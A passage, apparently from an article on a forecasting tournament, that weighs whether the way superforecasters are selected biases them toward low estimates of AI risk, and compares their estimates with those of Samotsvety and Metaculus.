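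How people become superforecasters could matter more. They earn the title by forecasting accurately over periods of up to about two years, when expecting little change is often accurate. That may favour people who generally expect the world to change slowly, the same assumption the Institute noticed among the sceptics in its 2023 project. Every superforecaster has passed through this filter, so it could lower the whole group's estimate. It may have selected people with good judgement, or people whose forecasting habits work well over two years but badly over eighty.

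Evidence from other forecasters with good records is mixed. A commenter on the tournament announcement noted that the forecasting group Samotsvety and the forecasting site Metaculus had done very well in recent contests, and that both gave higher estimates of AI risk than the average superforecaster. This may be because better forecasters see more danger, or because, as Narayanan and Kapoor suspect, people worried about AI are drawn to forecasting. Within the tournament, the participants who were best at predicting other people's answers gave lower estimates of every risk, but that skill may not make them better at judging the danger from AI.
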